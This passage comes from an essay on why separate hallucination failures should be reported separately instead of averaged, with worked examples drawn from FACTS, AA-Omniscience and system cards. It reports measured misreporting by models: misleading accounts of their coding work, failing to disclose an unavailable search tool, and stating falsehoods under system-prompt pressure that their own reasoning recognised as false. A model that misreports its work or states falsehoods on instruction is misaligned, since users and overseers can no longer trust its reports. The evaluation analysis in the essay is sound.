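| Unfaithfulness | Sometimes a model that represents the prompt badly | Little for a misreading, more if the text lacks the answer |
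| Error made despite knowledge | Outside the inequality | Depends on how sure the model is |

Ignorance and many fabrications are therefore the most likely to share a cause and a remedy. Supplying documents would help with both and could also correct some misconceptions. However, Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search fails to find the answer, ordinary grading still rewards guessing. A search is also unlikely to help a model that miscounts letters already in its prompt.

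## What treating the failures as one costs, and what to report instead

A single hallucination score can favour the wrong model for a particular job, and it can improve while one of the failures gets worse. Published results contain examples of both, but it is harder to say how often this has led anyone to choose a worse model.

### Choosing a model by its average

Suppose a company wants a model to summarise reports, and a leaderboard gives these invented failure rates for two candidates:

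| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a misconception | 4% | 12% |
| Accepts an invented entity | 30% | 6% |
| Adds an unsupported claim to a summary | 2% | 9% |
| Average | 12% | 9% |

B has the better average score. But over 10,000 summaries, A would produce about 200 with an unsupported claim and B about 900, so choosing B would give the company about 700 more faulty summaries.

A has the worse average even though it does better on two of the three tests, because the test with the widest spread has the most influence on a plain average. The models differ by 24 points on invented entities and by only 8 and 7 points on the other tests. A would come out ahead if invented entities counted for less than about 24% of the total and the other two tests split the rest equally.

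The counts assume that the company's reports resemble the test documents. Benchmark makers often select difficult items, so the real counts could be much lower for both models. The ranking on summaries is more likely to hold for the company's reports than the counts are.

### The FACTS average

The FACTS leaderboard averages a model's accuracy on four tasks. Cheng and colleagues recommend analysing the tasks separately for the most complete picture, and provide the average to make comparison easier. Some of their results show how much the average can hide:

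| Model | Average | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 46.5 | 54.8 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 65.0 |

Claude 4.5 Opus and o3 have nearly the same average score, and they are also close on images and search. But Opus leads by 26 points on supplied documents, and o3 leads by about the same amount on recall from memory. Someone who used the average to choose a model for document work could easily pick the much weaker one for that task.

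Even when the four tasks have equal weight, recall affects the overall ranking far more than search does, because its scores vary more. Across the 15 models on the leaderboard, the standard deviation is about 19 points for recall and only about 7 for search. The rank correlation between recall and grounding is about 0.28, or about 0.4 if we rank models on recall by their share of wrong answers instead of their accuracy. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.28 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.7.

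The average can also rise while one failure gets much worse. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4.5 Opus, the average rose by almost 5 points and the grounding score by 7. On recall, accuracy fell by less than 3 points, but the newer model declined only 14% of the questions, compared with 30% for the older one. As a result, wrong answers rose from about 37% to about 56% of all recall questions. FACTS counts "I don't know" and a wrong answer as equal failures, so this increase hardly affects the score.

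### Counting every abstention as a success

Counting every abstention as a success, as Deniz and colleagues did for models that rarely declined, causes the opposite problem, because a model that declined every question would score 100%. Under this rule, GPT-5 mini would move from 14th of 15 models on FACTS Parametric to first. It would score about 84%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 78%, although it answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

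Kalai and colleagues argue that giving models no credit for abstaining encourages them to guess. But full credit would encourage them not to answer. Reporting correct, wrong and declined answers separately avoids both problems, though people can still publicize only the favorable figures. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 came first on AA-Omniscience's accuracy measure and on its combined index, but 15th on its non-hallucination rate.

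### What developers report

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). It measured how often responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Both rates were lower for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the card gives the results only in a chart.

The first measure counts all falsehoods together, whatever their cause, from outdated facts to invented sources. The second tends to favour new models because the flagged errors came from earlier ones. A new model that makes just as many errors, but different ones, would repeat fewer of the flagged errors.

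In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that OpenAI gives almost no details of the test, not even the number of items. Readers need that number to judge how seriously to take a difference between models. If a model errs on 10% of items, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 items and about 1 point with 2,500.

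OpenAI reports two related tests as measures of deception. One gives the model a task that needs a search tool, makes the tool unavailable, and checks whether the response discloses this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. The other measures how often a model gives misleading reports about its coding work, which GPT-5.6 Sol did four times as often as Astra. Many users would call it a hallucination when a model reports a search that never happened.

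Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, separates the failures more clearly. (The model's successor came out in November, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The measures moved in different directions:

- In about 4,100 automated investigations, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous models. Anthropic calls this input hallucination, and it is a kind of unfaithfulness.
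- On AA-Omniscience, it gave more right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5, with about the same net score, much as Artificial Analysis found for Fable 5.1.
- On MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, it was less honest than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) steered it that way, it would write that the moon landing was faked, even though its reasoning identified the claim as false.

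Anthropic sums up the first set of tests by calling the model "somewhat more honest" and saying it "hallucinates less". Both descriptions fit those tests, but a reader who saw only these descriptions would not expect the model to give more wrong answers from memory or to be less honest under pressure. The moon landing case also shows why the cause matters. The model gives a popular falsehood even though it already has the facts, so supplying them would not help.

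In Google's FACTS results, the average score rose by 6.7 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, while the grounding score fell by 5.2, more than the margins of error can explain. The grounding test also fails responses that avoid the request, so Gemini 3 Pro may be less faithful to its sources, less helpful, or both.

| Release | Better | About the same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Any factual error, repeated errors | | |
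| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | Input hallucination | Net score on recall | Wrong answers from memory, honesty under pressure |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | Recall, search | Images | Grounding |

Measures can also improve together in one release of a series and diverge in a later one. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did better than any previous Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. Three releases are too few to show how often the failures diverge, and OpenAI's two measures use the same conversations, so it would be surprising if they had diverged.

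### A score that faults a physician

A composite can also fail because its parts don't measure what its name suggests. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue that hallucination measures lack validity when experts aren't involved early in creating the data. They collected answers from experts and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political expert helped write the voting questions, whereas the researchers wrote the medical questions themselves and had a physician answer them.

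One of their measures, the Total Hallucination Score, is

FCD − (FGR + FDF + ECS).

FCD is the number of factual-sounding claims per 100 words, and FGR is the number of references to real-world evidence. The other two measures count phrases that mark a text as fiction, which nobody used. A higher score is supposed to mean a greater risk of hallucination.

| | Expert | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
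| Voting | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| Medicine | 14.9 | 3.2 |

The medical figures are calculated from the published components. By this score, the physician's answers are more than four times as risky as GPT-3.5's, because he made many claims and cited nothing. He told the researchers that he would cite "med school" if he had to, but that doctors don't cite sources when talking to patients.

The formula doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so any expert who answers briefly and without references would score badly. That seems a more basic fault than bringing in the physician late. The study is also small, and the two subjects differ in their citation habits as well as in the expert's role, so it is weak evidence about when experts should join. It does support the easy precaution of scoring some answers known to be correct before using a metric on a model.

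### Can fixing one failure worsen another?

Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works on methods that act while a model answers, and concludes that researchers must measure faithfulness, factual correctness, informativeness and answer coverage separately. Context-aware decoding shows why. It compares the probability of each possible next token with the supplied passage (p₊) and without it (p₋), and scores the token as

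a log p₊ − b log p₋,

where a and b are weights. Tokens that the passage makes more likely get a boost.

Suppose the passage gives the year as 1987, but the correct year is 1978. With the passage, the model gives 1987 a probability of 0.4 and 1978 a probability of 0.5. Without it, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6. Ordinary decoding would choose 1978. If both weights are 1, the scores are log 4, or about 1.39, for 1987 and log(0.5/0.6), or about −0.18, for 1978. The model now chooses 1987, so its answer is faithful to the passage but false.

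This harm follows from how the method works, but the example doesn't show how often it occurs. That depends on how many passages are wrong and how confident the model is in a different answer. Even on ordinary question answering, the effect of a remedy can vary with the dataset. In an experiment Huang describes, labelling the sources in the prompt raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on TriviaQA, a drop small enough to be noise.

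The model releases include measured cases of one failure improving while another worsened. But a new release changes many things at once, so these cases can't show that fixing the first failure worsened the second. There is better evidence for the harm of hiding a decline inside an average than for the harm of applying one remedy to every failure.

### The case for a single index

Many people choose a general assistant without knowing what they will ask it, and they can't be expected to weigh six failure rates. An average is also more precise than the scores it combines. If the errors on the four FACTS tasks are independent, Gemini 3 Pro's average has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, while the margins for the separate tasks range from 1.6 to 3.6 points.

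A fixed index also gives developers a clear target and makes selective reporting harder. A company that publishes six rates can advertise whichever one improved, but if it has committed to an index in advance, it has to report the total even when the total gets worse.

None of this requires the failures to share a cause, since an index can be a deliberate composite. But someone has to declare the weights, and the natural weights are how often each situation arises and how much a failure costs. Suppose a user of the two invented models expects 10,000 summaries, 1,000 questions that invite a misconception and 500 that mention something nonexistent. If every failure costs the same, the totals are:

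- A: 200 + 40 + 150 = 390
- B: 900 + 120 + 30 = 1,050

For a law firm, accepting an invented court case could do far more harm than the other failures. Norman and colleagues mention lawyers who were disciplined in 2025 over hallucinated case law in their filings. If an accepted invention counts 20 times as much as any other failure, A's total rises to 3,240 and B's to 1,620. The ranking reverses once an accepted invention counts more than 6.5 times as much as the others. The right ranking depends on the user, so a public index should let readers change the weights.

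A clear target can also encourage gaming, and reporting several rates wouldn't prevent that. Norman and colleagues recall a team that announced a large improvement on an image-recognition benchmark in 2015, after submitting 200 models for scoring, more than all the other entrants combined. Fortune reports that AI companies similarly re-run evaluations under different conditions to raise their scores.

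A benchmark used as a target can also stop showing differences between models. Deniz and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model handled 93.8% of new harmful prompts safely and the largest only 85.5%. An existing safety leaderboard showed a gap of just 1.1 points because nearly every model scored close to the maximum.

### What to report

A report that lets readers build their own index, or ignore everybody else's, needs six things, in this order:

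1. Name the failure. "Accepts invented medicines" and "adds claims that the document does not support" are clear, while "hallucinates" is not. If the errors have mixed or unknown causes, call them falsehoods.
2. State the denominator and the number of items. A rate per question, per attempt, per response and per claim can rank the same models differently.
3. Report abstention separately. Give the shares of correct, partly correct, wrong and declined answers. For tests where declining is right, also show how often the model declines comparable questions that it should answer.
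4. Test each failure in at least two formats. If the ranking changes with the format, say so instead of averaging the difference away.
5. Report the correlation with general ability. This describes the benchmark, so its makers should calculate it across many models, using an ability score that gives no credit for abstaining or hallucinating less. Even with 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8.
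6. Publish the result for every item, with the model's response and the grade.

For model A, the main table might look like this. The figures are again invented.

| Failure | Format | Failed | Declined | Declined when it should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a misconception | Written answer | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Repeats a misconception | Multiple choice | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts an invented entity | Written answer | 30% | 70% | 3% |
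| Accepts an invented entity | Multiple choice | 22% | 78% | 9% |
| Adds an unsupported claim | Summary | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Adds an unsupported claim | Short answer from a passage | 3% | 6% | 4% |

The model accepts fewer invented entities in the fourth row than in the third, but it also declines more questions about real ones. It may just be more cautious in multiple choice, which the failure rate alone would not show.

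Item-level results can help show whether a difference between two models' totals is likely to be chance. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 questions, one model gets 100 wrong and the other 90. If they share 85 errors, the first model is wrong alone on 15 questions and the second on 5, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. If they share only 10 errors, those counts are 90 and 80, and chance could easily explain the gap. Outsiders can also use item-level results to find faulty answer keys and to test whether assuming one ability or two better predicts the answers.

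The main objection to publishing benchmark questions is that developers may train on them. Cheng and colleagues deal with this by releasing about half of the FACTS Parametric questions and keeping the rest private. Benchmark makers could publish every response to the public half and only totals for the private half. A model that does much better on the public half was probably trained on the public questions.

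FACTS meets much of this standard. It names its tasks, gives the number of items, and reports how often models decline to answer on the recall and search tests. But it tests each kind of failure in only one format, and its main table has no measure of general ability. Adding a second format would probably take the most work, because it needs new items and a new check of the grader. Developers could fix the denominators and report abstentions using results they already have.
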